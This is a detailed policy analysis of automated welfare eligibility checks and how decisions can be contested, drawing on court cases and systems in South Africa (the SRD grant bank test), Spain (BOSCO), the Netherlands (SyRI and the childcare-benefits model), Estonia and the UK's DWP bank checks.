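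### How the grant's checks work

The government launched the grant in May 2020 for people left without work by the covid pandemic, and has kept extending it since. About 8.5 million people now receive it (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Applicants must be between 18 and 59 and have an income of no more than R624 a month. Since April 2022 they have had to apply online.

According to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks grant applicants against the records of the home affairs department, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax authority. It also asks the banks how much money came into each applicant's account that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624. If the two checks conflict, the bank's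 information prevails. SASSA repeats both checks every month.

Both sides accepted in court that the government records are unreliable. Someone who lost a job a year ago may still appear in the unemployment fund's files as a worker. In October 2021 the research unit SALDRU reported that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners cited a similar rate of 33 per cent at the appeal. SALDRU inferred its figure from the age of the data and how quickly people change jobs, so the estimate is rough. It also predates the 2022 rules.

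### Why a deposit is a poor sign of income

A bank can report that R700 arrived in an account, but not what the money was for. It may be a loan, a payout from a savings club, or money the account holder received for a neighbour who has no account. Some families share one account, so one person's wages can count against another's eligibility.

Transfers within a household can also make the same money count twice. Suppose a brother and sister each earn R400 from odd jobs, paid into their own accounts. Both are well under the limit. The brother then sends his sister R300 to buy food for them both. Her deposits now total R700 and she loses the grant, although together they have earned only R800. The test can also err in the other direction, because someone who earns R3,000 in cash and never banks it will appear to have no income.

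The National Treasury argued that no other method proves a person's means as reliably as the bank test. That is probably right for people with a regular salary. But many of the people this grant is for live on irregular work and help from relatives, so the size of a deposit is a weak guide to their means. SASSA itself called the bank test a blunt instrument in its reports.

### A refusal caused by funeral money

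In a Daily Maverick article, two lawyers involved in the appeal give the example of an unemployed person who collects money for an aunt's funeral. In a hypothetical version with invented figures, Nomsa has no income, and twenty relatives each send her R200 in June. She pays the whole R4,000 to the undertaker and the caterer. The software compares R4,000 with the R624 limit and refuses her grant for June. It has made no error in arithmetic or in reading the bank's data, so an official who repeated the check would get the same answer.

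A receipt from the undertaker would settle the matter, but the regulations that Twala examined barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The tribunal would therefore have looked at the same R4,000 without the receipt. A high rejection rate is unsurprising under that rule, so the tribunal's rejection of 99 per cent of appeals, a figure that the campaigners called a "massive red flag", is poor evidence that the original refusals were right.

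Appealing also takes a lot of work for a grant of R370. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined* explained in November 2026 that applicants must file a separate appeal for each month and wait 60 to 90 days for the outcome. The tribunal examines SASSA's records, the bank checks and the income databases. An applicant who still disagrees has 180 days to go to the High Court, which is not realistic for someone who cannot afford food.

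SASSA could reduce such refusals without employing more reviewers. If the software used the middle value of the last three months' deposits, Nomsa's figures of R0, R0 and R4,000 would give R0, and she would qualify. But a man who started a R4,000 job in June would have the same figures. A formula based only on the amounts can't distinguish between them, so somebody has to ask what the money was.

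### Why the number of recipients fell

Approvals for the grant fell by almost half between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only and gave priority to the bank test. The monthly figures are in the judgment, and the approval rate can be calculated from them.

| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved | Income limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% | R595, used only in appeals |
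| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% | R350 |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% | R624 |

Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the decline to the updated digital process. It compares 16 million early beneficiaries, the highest figure, with 5.6 million in April 2022, the lowest. The table suggests that the immediate fall came from fewer people applying, because the checks approved the same share of applications in April as in March.

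The online requirement may have kept some people from applying, but it can't explain most of the drop, because applications had recovered to 14 million a year later, when people still had to apply online. The new regulations also set the income limit at R350 and restricted payment to people who had applied since 1 April 2022. Many may not have reapplied by the end of the month. The government raised the limit to R624 in August 2022, after a campaign group sued.

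The lower approval rate in 2023 is more suggestive, because the income limit was higher by then. Harsher checks could have caused it, but so could more applicants with too much income. Distinguishing the two would require investigating a sample of refused applicants to find out what they really lived on.

### The High Court's ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice (a think tank) and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled largely in their favour. He accepted that the state needs safeguards when it hands out public money, but held that they must be reasonable and must not exist to keep eligible people out.

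Twala found that the bank test was unfair and unreasonable and breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. He read "income" as money received regularly from work or investments, and "financial support" as regular support that someone has a right to, which excludes occasional gifts. Nomsa's R4,000 would be neither. He also called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date.

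The judge allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants intrusive questions about how they obtain basic necessities and how much money they received last month, including gifts, because the answers can help to establish income. He criticised the regulations for leaving conflicts between the bank test and the databases to officials' discretion without adequate rules.

The state had conceded that appeals were too narrow and argued that widening them would correct mistakes. Twala was not satisfied, because the applicant would still suffer from the delay. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the ruling requires the tribunal to accept new evidence and the government to deal with late payments. Each month, between 10 and 15 per cent of successful applicants were not paid, so even a successful appeal did not guarantee payment. Twala also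 ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively.

### The state's defence on appeal

Twala gave the state permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, representing the Treasury, said that no system dealing with millions of applications is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made", as Damons reports. He put the cost of a larger grant and a higher income limit at R93 billion to R139 billion a year.

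In the High Court, the state claimed that leaving irregular payments out of income would alone cost up to R60 billion a year. At R4,440 per person per year, that would pay for 13.5 million additional people. The government estimates that 18.3 million people are below the income limit, and 8.5 million already receive the grant, which leaves 9.8 million. The R60 billion figure therefore looks too high unless this change would bring in many people outside that estimate.

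Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the social development department, defended automation by arguing that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", as the system has about 15 million people on it. If officials spent five minutes on each person every month, the work would take 1.25 million hours a month, or more than 8,000 officials working 150 hours each. This is a strong argument against having an official check everyone.

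His case against having a person check disputed refusals is weaker. About 6.5 million people on the system do not receive the grant. If a tenth of them objected in a given month and each objection took ten minutes to check, SASSA would need about 720 officials. The real number could be much higher or lower, since nobody knows how many people would object if they could add evidence, but it would be a staffing problem of ordinary size.

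The judges concentrated on access. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who were unable to buy a phone, and Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. That remedy is better suited to errors such as an old employment record than to Nomsa's case, because the bank reported her deposit accurately.

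The court had still not ruled in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028 and is delaying a permanent income-support policy until it knows which checks are lawful.

### What national law says about human intervention

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Global Center on AI Governance joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside body that assists the judges. Its lawyers write in the Daily Maverick that section 71 of the Act guarantees a right to human intervention and a clear explanation.

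Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act covers automated decisions that are based on a profile of someone, such as their creditworthiness or conduct, and that have legal consequences or affect them substantially. It exempts decisions governed by a law that specifies appropriate measures to protect people's interests. For decisions about contracts, the protective measures must let people make representations and tell them enough about the underlying logic to do so. Unlike the comparable European rules on contesting a decision, the Act doesn't expressly require a human to decide.

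Even so, a benefits law that bars people from explaining a deposit would probably not meet any sensible standard of appropriate measures. The state could argue that a sum of deposits is not a profile. Twala based his findings about the bank test on the Constitution, so the appeal court could uphold them without deciding what section 71 means.

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 requires a public authority to name two bodies before it automates an administrative act: the one responsible for the program's specifications, supervision and quality control, and the one that answers legal challenges. This tells applicants whom to challenge, but the requirement does not ensure that anyone reviews an individual case before it is decided.

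### BOSCO and the request for its source code

Spain offers a discount on electricity bills, the *bono social*, to poorer households, large families and some pensioners. People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO checks public records to determine whether the applicant qualifies, and the company's employee may see little more than the result.

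Civio, a Spanish non-profit that campaigns for open government, had built its own online tool to help people check whether they were entitled to the discount. Civio alleged that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners and large families. In 2018 it asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code.

Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results but let it withhold the code as intellectual property. Lower courts upheld the refusal in 2021 and 2024, partly because they feared publication would make the program less secure. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those decisions in judgment 1119/2025 and held that Civio was entitled to the code.

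The court reasoned that intellectual property is not an absolute barrier to disclosure, particularly when the state owns a program that applies public rules. It also refused to assume that secrecy keeps software safe, since outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses. It gave weight to BOSCO's effect on vulnerable people's access to a social benefit. The ruling concerned access to the code, so it did not establish how many people BOSCO had wrongly refused.

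### What code reveals and single cases conceal

An error in a rule is hard to spot by checking a single case. Suppose the law grants a discount to anyone whose income is at or below a limit, but a programmer writes only "below". The program then refuses a pensioner whose income is exactly at the limit. An employee who checks the pensioner's file finds the right name, the right pension and a refusal from the official system, and has no obvious reason to doubt it. Someone who compares the code with the law can see that the program will refuse everyone with that income. Because the state sets minimum pensions at fixed amounts, thousands of people could have exactly that income.

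Code can also show how a program handles missing information. If a regional register does not respond, the program might trigger a request for documents or might treat a family with four children as childless. The family's refusal letter could then be identical to one sent to a family with no children. A reviewer who handles 30 such files in a month might begin to suspect a fault, but probably nobody would if each file went to a different reviewer.

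Disclosing code has limits. The code does not contain applicants' records, so it cannot show that someone's address is out of date, and outsiders need some assurance that the published version is the one in use. In South Africa, the bank test's basic rule is already known, and the code would probably reveal nothing new about how it treats the funeral money. Nomsa's difficulty is that the rule gives her no chance to explain the deposit. In Spain, applicants excluded by a hidden coding error may have all the right documents and still not know what to contest.

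### A public register that cannot show how caseworkers decide

Many European cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 study by de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, examines the entry for Avola in the register of a Dutch city given a fictitious name. Avola applies welfare law through a set of written rules, and municipal caseworkers use its result when deciding who is eligible for benefits.

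The entry is fairly detailed by the standards of such registers. It lists the datasets and legal articles Avola uses, explains how to complain, and stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. But a legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out that it does not describe the circumstances in which caseworkers decide. They might have little time, or have to justify each departure from Avola to quality-control staff. The entry supports only one of the five conditions for a person to really make the decision, namely that the caseworker has the authority to do so.

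Busuioc argues that accountability for such mixed decisions covers both how the algorithm reached its output and what role that output played in the official's decision. A register can easily describe the algorithm, but to describe the output's role, the city would have to publish facts about its own office, such as caseloads, how often caseworkers depart from Avola, and how often complaints succeed.

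The entry also states that the city assessed Avola's effects on data protection and on fundamental rights, but gives only a "yes" for each. The fundamental rights assessment, which the researchers obtained from municipal staff, states that the city carried out "legal tests" but does not describe them. Under the question of how the city measured errors, the response is that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without measuring the errors, the city had no basis for calling them marginal. Complaints might have provided some evidence, but the city sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that nobody may be looking for patterns across them.

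The study had only eight participants, and its accounts of wrongly refused benefits are scenarios rather than documented cases. It found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, but it showed that even specialists reading the register entry could not tell whether the human safeguard works. An ombudsman's employee said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power". Registers can still be useful to a city's own staff, who must find out which systems they run and what the risks are before they can fill in an entry.

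### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

The cases suggest that contestability takes six things. The table applies them to the refusal of Nomsa's grant.

| What the person needs | In Nomsa's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that SASSA has refused June's grant, with the deadline for a reply | She finds out when the money does not arrive |
| Reasons | "Your deposits of R4,000 were above the limit of R624" | She may try to disprove something that did not count against her |
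| The data used | A list of the 20 deposits, with dates | She cannot tell a bank's mistake from a misunderstanding |
| A way to add context | A place to send the undertaker's receipt, online or at an office | The reviewer sees only what the software saw |
| A reviewer who can change the result | An official who may decide that the R4,000 was not income | A sympathetic official repeats the refusal |
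| Payment meanwhile | R370 for June while SASSA considers her reply | She wins in September but had no money for food in June |

These safeguards depend on one another. Nomsa's receipt can help her only if she can send it to an official who has the authority to overrule the bank test. Australia's aged-care system has reviewers but explains poorly how people's answers led to the result. HMRC's letters gave parents a reason and a way to reply, but HMRC sent them only after it had stopped the parents' Child Benefit. In connected services, the data used should include the name of the office that supplied each entry, since that office may be the only one able to correct it. Access logs record who has looked at someone's file, so they would not tell Nomsa why she was refused.

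Paying the grant during an appeal is the most expensive item and the easiest to abuse. If a million people appealed and each received three months' grant, it would cost R1.11 billion, about 3 per cent of the grant's 2024–25 budget of R33.6 billion. SASSA would recover little of this from people who lost their appeals, and some would appeal just to get the money. SASSA could limit the cost by continuing payments only for people who had qualified the month before. It could also decide appeals faster, and provisional payment would matter much less if decisions came within two weeks.

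A system with all six can still leave a widespread fault uncorrected, because it relies on individuals to complain. Someone other than the applicant therefore has to be able to examine the program and the pattern of complaints, as Civio tried to do.

### Research on designing for contestability

Most people who contest a decision have help. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) draws on interviews about a public system that detects illegal holiday rentals. It reports that people's ability to object depended on frontline officials and on third parties who helped them make sense of the decision. An online form designed for an informed person acting alone, with a phone and enough time, leaves out this help.

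Yurrita Semperena also tested what makes an automated decision seem fair. In an online experiment, explanations and the chance to appeal improved people's views of the information they received and of the procedure, but human oversight had no demonstrable effect. A later study found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer, though people's views also depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model the organisation used and where its data came from. She concludes that human intervention should mean more than having an official make the final decision.

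These studies measure perceived fairness, and an appeal can seem fair without being effective. People who have only read a description of a tribunal might rate it as fair even if it rejects 99 per cent of appeals. Researchers could test effectiveness better by giving refused applicants different ways to respond and counting how many wrong refusals each one corrected, and how quickly. South Africa could do this by having staff at some SASSA offices help applicants explain disputed deposits, then comparing the results with those from offices that offer only a kiosk.

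## Linked data in the Netherlands and Estonia: monitoring and personal control

In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system that searched linked government records for signs of fraud. It did so even though human analysts checked the system's flags before investigators saw them. A right to contest decisions would have done little for most residents whose records SyRI searched, because the state made no decision about them. Estonia also links its registers, but it lets residents see many of the searches of their records and uses some of the links to offer parents benefits they haven't applied for. The UK government has gained the power to make banks check benefit claimants' accounts.

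### How SyRI produced risk reports

SyRI is short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication. From 2014, Dutch law let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate form an alliance and ask the social affairs minister to run the system on their records. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data these bodies could contribute, including work, taxes, property, fines, debts, pensions, benefits and whether someone had health insurance. The government had used SyRI only in districts it considered problem areas, and the court knew of five projects under the law.

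Each body in the alliance first decided which of its data the project needed. The Benefits Intelligence Agency then combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software compared the coded records with a risk model, which assigned points for each suspicious circumstance, or indicator. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a "potential hit". The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed apparent false alarms and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each of these cases to the bodies that had requested the search. The minister could keep a report for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could also request it.

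The government's examples included a person who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance meant for married couples, and someone who registers several vehicles in a short time and rents several garages. Suppose the first circumstance adds 6 points, the second adds 3, and the cut-off is 8. A man who has just left his wife and is storing and selling his late father's vans scores 9 and becomes a hit. An analyst might guess that the healthcare allowance is out of date, but could learn about the vans only by asking him.

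The model gave more points to rarer indicators, which is a doubtful way to measure risk. If 1 household in 1,000 has mismatched allowances, and so does 1 fraudulent household in 1,000, the mismatch is no evidence of fraud, however unusual it is. An indicator's points should depend on how much more common it is among people who commit fraud. The government told the court that the inspectorate had validated its model and indicators, but gave the court no way to check this.

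SyRI grew out of cruder projects. One, begun in 2005, compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Very low water use might mean that nobody lives at an address, or that the tenant showers at the gym to save money.

### Why the court ruled against it

A coalition of civil-society groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, meaning a fair balance between what the public gains and what the people affected lose.

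The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It thought the state should use new technology against fraud, and it didn't require proof in advance that SyRI worked. The claimants called the system an untargeted dragnet, but the court found that the law's closed list of data categories ruled out random collection.

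The law failed the fair balance test mainly because of secrecy. The government would not reveal the risk model, the indicators or the data used in a particular project, because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed. Residents could ask to see the register of reports, but the only notice the law required was an announcement in the Government Gazette that a project was starting, so those who didn't read the Gazette had little reason to ask.

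Secrecy also kept the court from checking for bias. SyRI could have linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background without anyone intending it. Using it only in poorer districts could also make its assumptions seem confirmed, just as extra patrols in an area can make a prediction of high crime there seem correct. The court found that nobody outside the system could tell whether the safeguards against discrimination worked, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

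The court's other main objection was to the amount of data. It accepted that the purpose of the data sharing was specific enough, but found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each participating body judged only whether its own files were necessary. A tax official might reasonably approve the tax data and a municipal official the housing data, but no independent person had to consider beforehand whether a project needed all the data combined. A national steering group advised the minister on each project, but its advice was not binding, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

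The government also pointed to the analysts' check for false alarms. The court considered this check insufficient because the public could not see how analysts made the final selection and the people concerned were not told the result. The court was not judging the analysts' competence. Even if they were careful, outsiders could not verify their work because the process was secret.

Even analysts who made no mistakes could not have limited the monitoring, because they reviewed hits only after the state had combined people's records. Suppose a project covers 10,000 residents, the software produces 200 hits and the analysts discard 120 of them. Sparing 120 people an investigation is valuable, but the state has still combined the tax, debt and benefit records of all 10,000, and the analysts never see the other 9,800. Giving the analysts more time, evidence and authority would help only the people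 among the 200 hits.

The judgment also shows why human involvement matters less under Article 8 than under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts only solely automated decisions. The Hague court left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision. It was enough that a report had a significant effect on someone's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed, so the court could review the system even though an analyst was involved.

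The court removed the legal force of the provisions on SyRI but left the general power to exchange data in place, and it stated that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. It also refused to order the release of the risk models, so the claimants won without learning how SyRI had scored anyone. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, several municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and the state did not appeal. The court might have upheld a system that used less data, published its indicators and had an independent review before each project.

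### What officials saw in the childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a different system, which the tax authority ran itself. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score claims by how likely they were to be wrong, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a claimant's lack of Dutch nationality raised the score, and that officials were not told why a claim had scored highly. The Dutch data-protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

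If a parent's score was high because she was a Polish citizen, the official could not discover this and disregard the score. The official could only search her file for a problem. A year of childcare produces contracts, invoices and payment records, so a determined reader will often find a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Under the tax authority's strict approach, which lasted for years, a small defect like that could oblige a family to repay the whole year's benefit. The official's review could therefore turn a discriminatory score into a large debt that looked justified.

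The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests that telling the officials why files were chosen might not have been enough, but it would at least have given a conscientious official grounds to object. The model was only one cause of the scandal. The tax authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used particular childcare agencies, and the strict repayment rule would have been ruinous however the authority had chosen the files. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

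The two systems failed in different ways. SyRI combined far more data than most residents could have expected, and the court case was about that intrusion rather than any individual's debt. The childcare model scored only people who had claimed a benefit, but the officials who reviewed its choices did not understand them.

### What Estonia's data tracker shows

Estonia's public bodies exchange data through X-Road, a system that lets one body's software request particular records from another's. X-Road handled almost 986 million requests in 2018, according to e-Estonia, a site that promotes the country's digital government. Linked data is therefore routine in public services there, as in the Netherlands, but Estonia's residents can find out about much of it.

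Estonian residents can use the data tracker on eesti.ee, the state portal, to see which body consulted their records, when and for what purpose, as Plantera explains in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. For example, a resident can find out that a neighbour who is a doctor, but not their doctor, opened their medical file. Maarja Kirss, an official at the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate, argues that officials are less likely to look up people's records out of curiosity when they know that the person can find out. That is plausible, though she gives no figures for how many such searches the tracker prevents.

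The tracker shows access only from databases whose owners have connected them, although Plantera writes that it records every access by a government database or register. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page, the authority supplies a common protocol, and the owner of each database must build its own connection. In July, the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) drafted a bill that would make the connection compulsory for databases on X-Road, with exceptions, and let people see requests from the last three years unless a database's own rules set a shorter period. The proposed requirement suggests that some databases are not yet connected.

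Some of the missing requests have concerned sensitive matters. *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025), a letter to the justice minister, welcomes changes that let people see requests made through the enforcement register, which deals with debt collection. It argues that the tracker should cover as many requests as possible, since the constitution gives people a right to know which of their data the state processes. Some gaps are reasonable, because immediately telling suspects about a police search could ruin an investigation. But if the law doesn't define such exceptions clearly, residents who see no requests in their log can't tell whether nobody looked at their data or the tracker left out the search.

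The tracker also leaves out private companies, except when they help provide a public service. It does not record the kind of access involved in Estonia's largest data breach, in which hackers stole details of about 750,000 people through a flaw in pharmacy software.

A resident who finds a suspicious entry in the tracker can ask the body that made the search for an explanation and complain to the Inspectorate, but only after someone has read the data. Fines for misuse are typically no more than €100, and a complaint will fail if the law allowed the search. The tracker therefore helps residents hold officials to the rules but gives them no say over what the rules permit.

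The tracker also depends on people checking it. The 2018 figure comes to about 750 requests for each of Estonia's 1.3 million residents. Many requests don't concern a particular person, but even a tenth of that number would be a long list to read. The tracker is probably most useful to people who already suspect misuse of their data, such as a patient whose neighbour seems to know about her illness.

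A similar tracker would have addressed one of the objections to SyRI, because residents of a searched district could have learned that the system had processed their records. They still would not have known what the indicators were, and no independent person would have reviewed the project in advance. Estonian politicians have not settled how extensively data should be linked. In a March 2026 discussion published in the parliamentary journal Riigikogu Toimetised (2026), members of six parties were divided between using data to improve services and fears that privacy would gradually shrink.

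### Benefits without an application

Estonia's Social Insurance Board began offering family benefits without an application in October 2019. According to an account published by OECD OPSI (2019), the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, 97 per cent of parents already applied, so the application seemed unnecessary. The main gain was therefore convenience. If the other 3 per cent were all entitled, the change would also have reached roughly 400 more families a year, based on about 14,000 births in Estonia in 2019.

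Every night, the board's software checks the population register for new births, according to OECD OPSI. When it finds one, it obtains the names of the child and the parents, then uses the parents' names to request data from the Tax and Customs Board. ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits* reports that the parents receive an electronic offer, which they can confirm. Officials do little in an ordinary case, but the offer is not accepted until the parent acts, and a correct offer of money will harm few parents.

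The Family Benefits Act, as published in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, lets the board use data on periods of military service as well as births. When a child is stillborn, the health information system reports this to the board, which checks the information and notifies the parent of a right to childbirth allowance and parental benefit. This spares a grieving parent from describing the death on a form, but it also gives a benefits agency a painful medical fact from a health record when the parent hasn't asked the agency for anything. Some parents will be grateful for the letter, and others will be distressed that the agency knew.

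Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the Social Insurance Board, which also offers benefits to families, cancelled child benefit for nearly 3,000 children, most of whom lived abroad. Only residents qualify, so the cancellations may well have been correct. But if the Board can use the population register to offer benefits when a child is born, it could also use it to open an inquiry when the family seems to have moved. HMRC used flight records in much the same way. Parents who welcome the offer have no assurance that the data link will always be used for the same purpose.

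### Bank checks on British benefit claimants

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search for accounts that suggest a wrong benefit payment. The power covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. The government justifies it in DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) by pointing to overpayments of £9.5 billion in 2024–25. DWP already gets payroll data from HMRC, but it has no timely way to check how much claimants have saved or how long they have spent abroad.

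Early checks can also protect claimants who make honest mistakes. People with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot get Universal Credit. Suppose a woman inherits £20,000, doesn't realise that she must report it, and DWP keeps paying her £400 a month. She would owe £9,600 if DWP found out after two years, but £1,200 if a bank check revealed the money after three months.

DWP starts a check by sending a bank an eligibility verification notice. The notice contains criteria, such as savings above £16,000 or signs of a long stay abroad, but no claimants' names. The bank finds every account that receives one of the three benefits, along with other accounts held by the same people, and compares them with the criteria. It sends DWP the names, dates of birth and account details of those who match, and explains how they meet the criteria. It must not send lists of transactions or sensitive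 data, such as ethnic origin, except to confirm that someone receives the benefit. A notice can require the bank to report this information regularly for up to a year.

Leaving out the names protects claimants' data but widens the search. A daughter may manage her disabled mother's Pension Credit and have it paid into her own account. If the daughter has £30,000 in savings, the bank may report her, although she claims nothing. Banks can also report landlords who receive a tenant's rent directly and people who share an account with a claimant. DWP must then work out that the information is irrelevant, keep it from the staff who handle claims, and destroy it.

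Under the code, DWP staff will always decide whether to make further inquiries and whether to change a benefit. Before suspending a payment, they must consider all the relevant information DWP holds, including what the claimant has declared and whether the law disregards some of the money, as it does with certain compensation payments. Such a rule would have required HMRC staff to look at the payroll data in 2025. But the code does not require DWP to hear from the claimant before suspending a payment, so an official who has read every file may still not know that £17,000 of a claimant's savings belongs to her sister.

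Privacy campaigners object mainly to the bank's search, which happens before any official is involved. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, has campaigned against the power as financial surveillance of people nobody suspects. The ICO's *Eligibility Verification Measure in the Public Authorities Bill* likewise interpreted the notice to mean that the bank itself identifies and assesses the accounts. DWP therefore promises a human decision only for the people the bank reports, although the bank searches the accounts of everyone who receives the benefit there. DWP replies that it learns nothing about people who don't match. This is a substantial safeguard, which SyRI's agencies offered only in part by coding the records. Claimants may still dislike that being poor enough to need help subjects them to a monthly search.

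Oversight is stronger than it was for SyRI, but most of it comes late. DWP must record why each notice is necessary and proportionate, and a senior civil servant must approve it, so the department reviews its own request. An independent person will report on the power every 12 months, after DWP has used it. A bank can appeal to a tribunal against a notice, for example if it is too burdensome. Account holders cannot appeal to a tribunal against the search, but they can complain about how DWP uses their data and challenge any decision about their benefit. DWP won't tell them each time a bank shares their details, but if it contacts them about a claim, it will say what information prompted it to do so.

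Andrew Western (2026) announced the final code on 14 May in a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*. The Act required a code before DWP could issue any notices, and the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) notes that the code's publication meant the department could start. DWP plans to begin with a small number of banks, refine the criteria to reduce false matches, and then gradually add more. The code gives no date for the wider rollout. Until the first independent report, the public will have little basis for judging how many matches turn out to be innocent.

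### How the systems compare

The table compares SyRI, the Dutch childcare model, Estonia's family benefits and the UK's bank checks on the features that determine how intrusive a search is.

| | SyRI | Dutch childcare model | Estonian family benefits | UK bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find possible fraud in taxes, benefits and work | Choose claims for review | Offer parents money | Find wrong payments of three benefits |
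| Trigger | A project in a chosen district, with no suspicion of individual residents | A claim for the benefit | The registration of a birth | A notice to a bank, with no suspicion of individual holders |
| Share of the population scanned | Everyone in the project's files | People who claimed the benefit | Families with a new child | Holders of accounts that receive the benefits, at banks with a notice |
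| Reuse of data | Up to 17 categories, from many bodies | Nationality used to predict errors | Birth, tax and other records used to work out benefits | Banks' customer records used to check claims, and possibly other benefits |
| Visibility to the person | A Gazette notice, and a register on request | Parents did not learn why the model chose them | The offer itself, and the tracker where the register is connected | General notices, and a message if DWP needs to act |
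| Ability to refuse | None | Only by not claiming | Parents can leave the offer unconfirmed, but only after the search | Only by giving up the benefit |

None of these features is decisive on its own. The Dutch childcare model had a narrow trigger and scanned only claimants, but it was still discriminatory. An agency's own description of its purpose is an especially weak guide. The Dutch minister said that projects in SyRI's districts also aimed to offer care and support to people who avoided it, and DWP says its checks will help claimants receive the right amount. Both statements may be sincere, but a better test is the worst thing that can happen to someone because of the search. For an Estonian parent, that is usually an unwanted offer, while for a British claimant it can be a suspended payment or a fraud investigation.

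### Searching for people who need help

A public office cannot offer unrequested help without checking information about people who did not ask for it. Suppose an energy office wants to give a heating grant to pensioners with low incomes. Of the 100,000 pensioners on its register, 8,000 qualify but have never applied. Pensioners who are ill, isolated or have trouble reading are the least likely to apply, so waiting for applications would leave out many of the people who most need the money. But to find the 8,000, the office must also check the incomes of 92,000 people who will gain nothing from the check.

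To keep this search from becoming intrusive monitoring, the office should collect only what the grant requires. It needs to know only whether each pensioner's income is below the limit, so the tax authority could answer "yes" or "no" without sharing the figures. The office may need that answer once a year, but not every night. It could delete the 92,000 negative answers the same day. The search would still intrude on people who never asked for it, but much less than a permanent file of every pensioner's finances would.

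Responding to a specific event can narrow the search further. Estonia's software reacts to a birth, and the energy office could react to the death of a spouse, which often reduces a household's income. That might mean checking 4,000 people a year instead of 100,000. But it would miss pensioners who have been poor for decades and whose circumstances haven't changed. An office that wants to reach them has to search more widely, and it should be able to show that enough of them will benefit.

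Reuse is harder to control. While looking for people to help, the office may discover that a pensioner receives another benefit he isn't entitled to. If it tells investigators, other pensioners will learn to fear its offers, and the poorest may be the first to avoid the office. If it ignores the discovery, the public goes on paying a wrongful claim. One compromise would let the office tell him about the mistake and correct future payments, but forbid it to use the search as the basis for a penalty. The rule would have to be in law, because a later government could easily cancel a promise made in a leaflet.

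People should also be able to refuse, in advance, a search that exists only to help them. The office could write to all pensioners a month before the search and leave out those who object. It would need to keep a list of objectors, but that is little data for the control it gives them. Estonian parents can refuse the money by not confirming the offer, but by then the board has already consulted their records.

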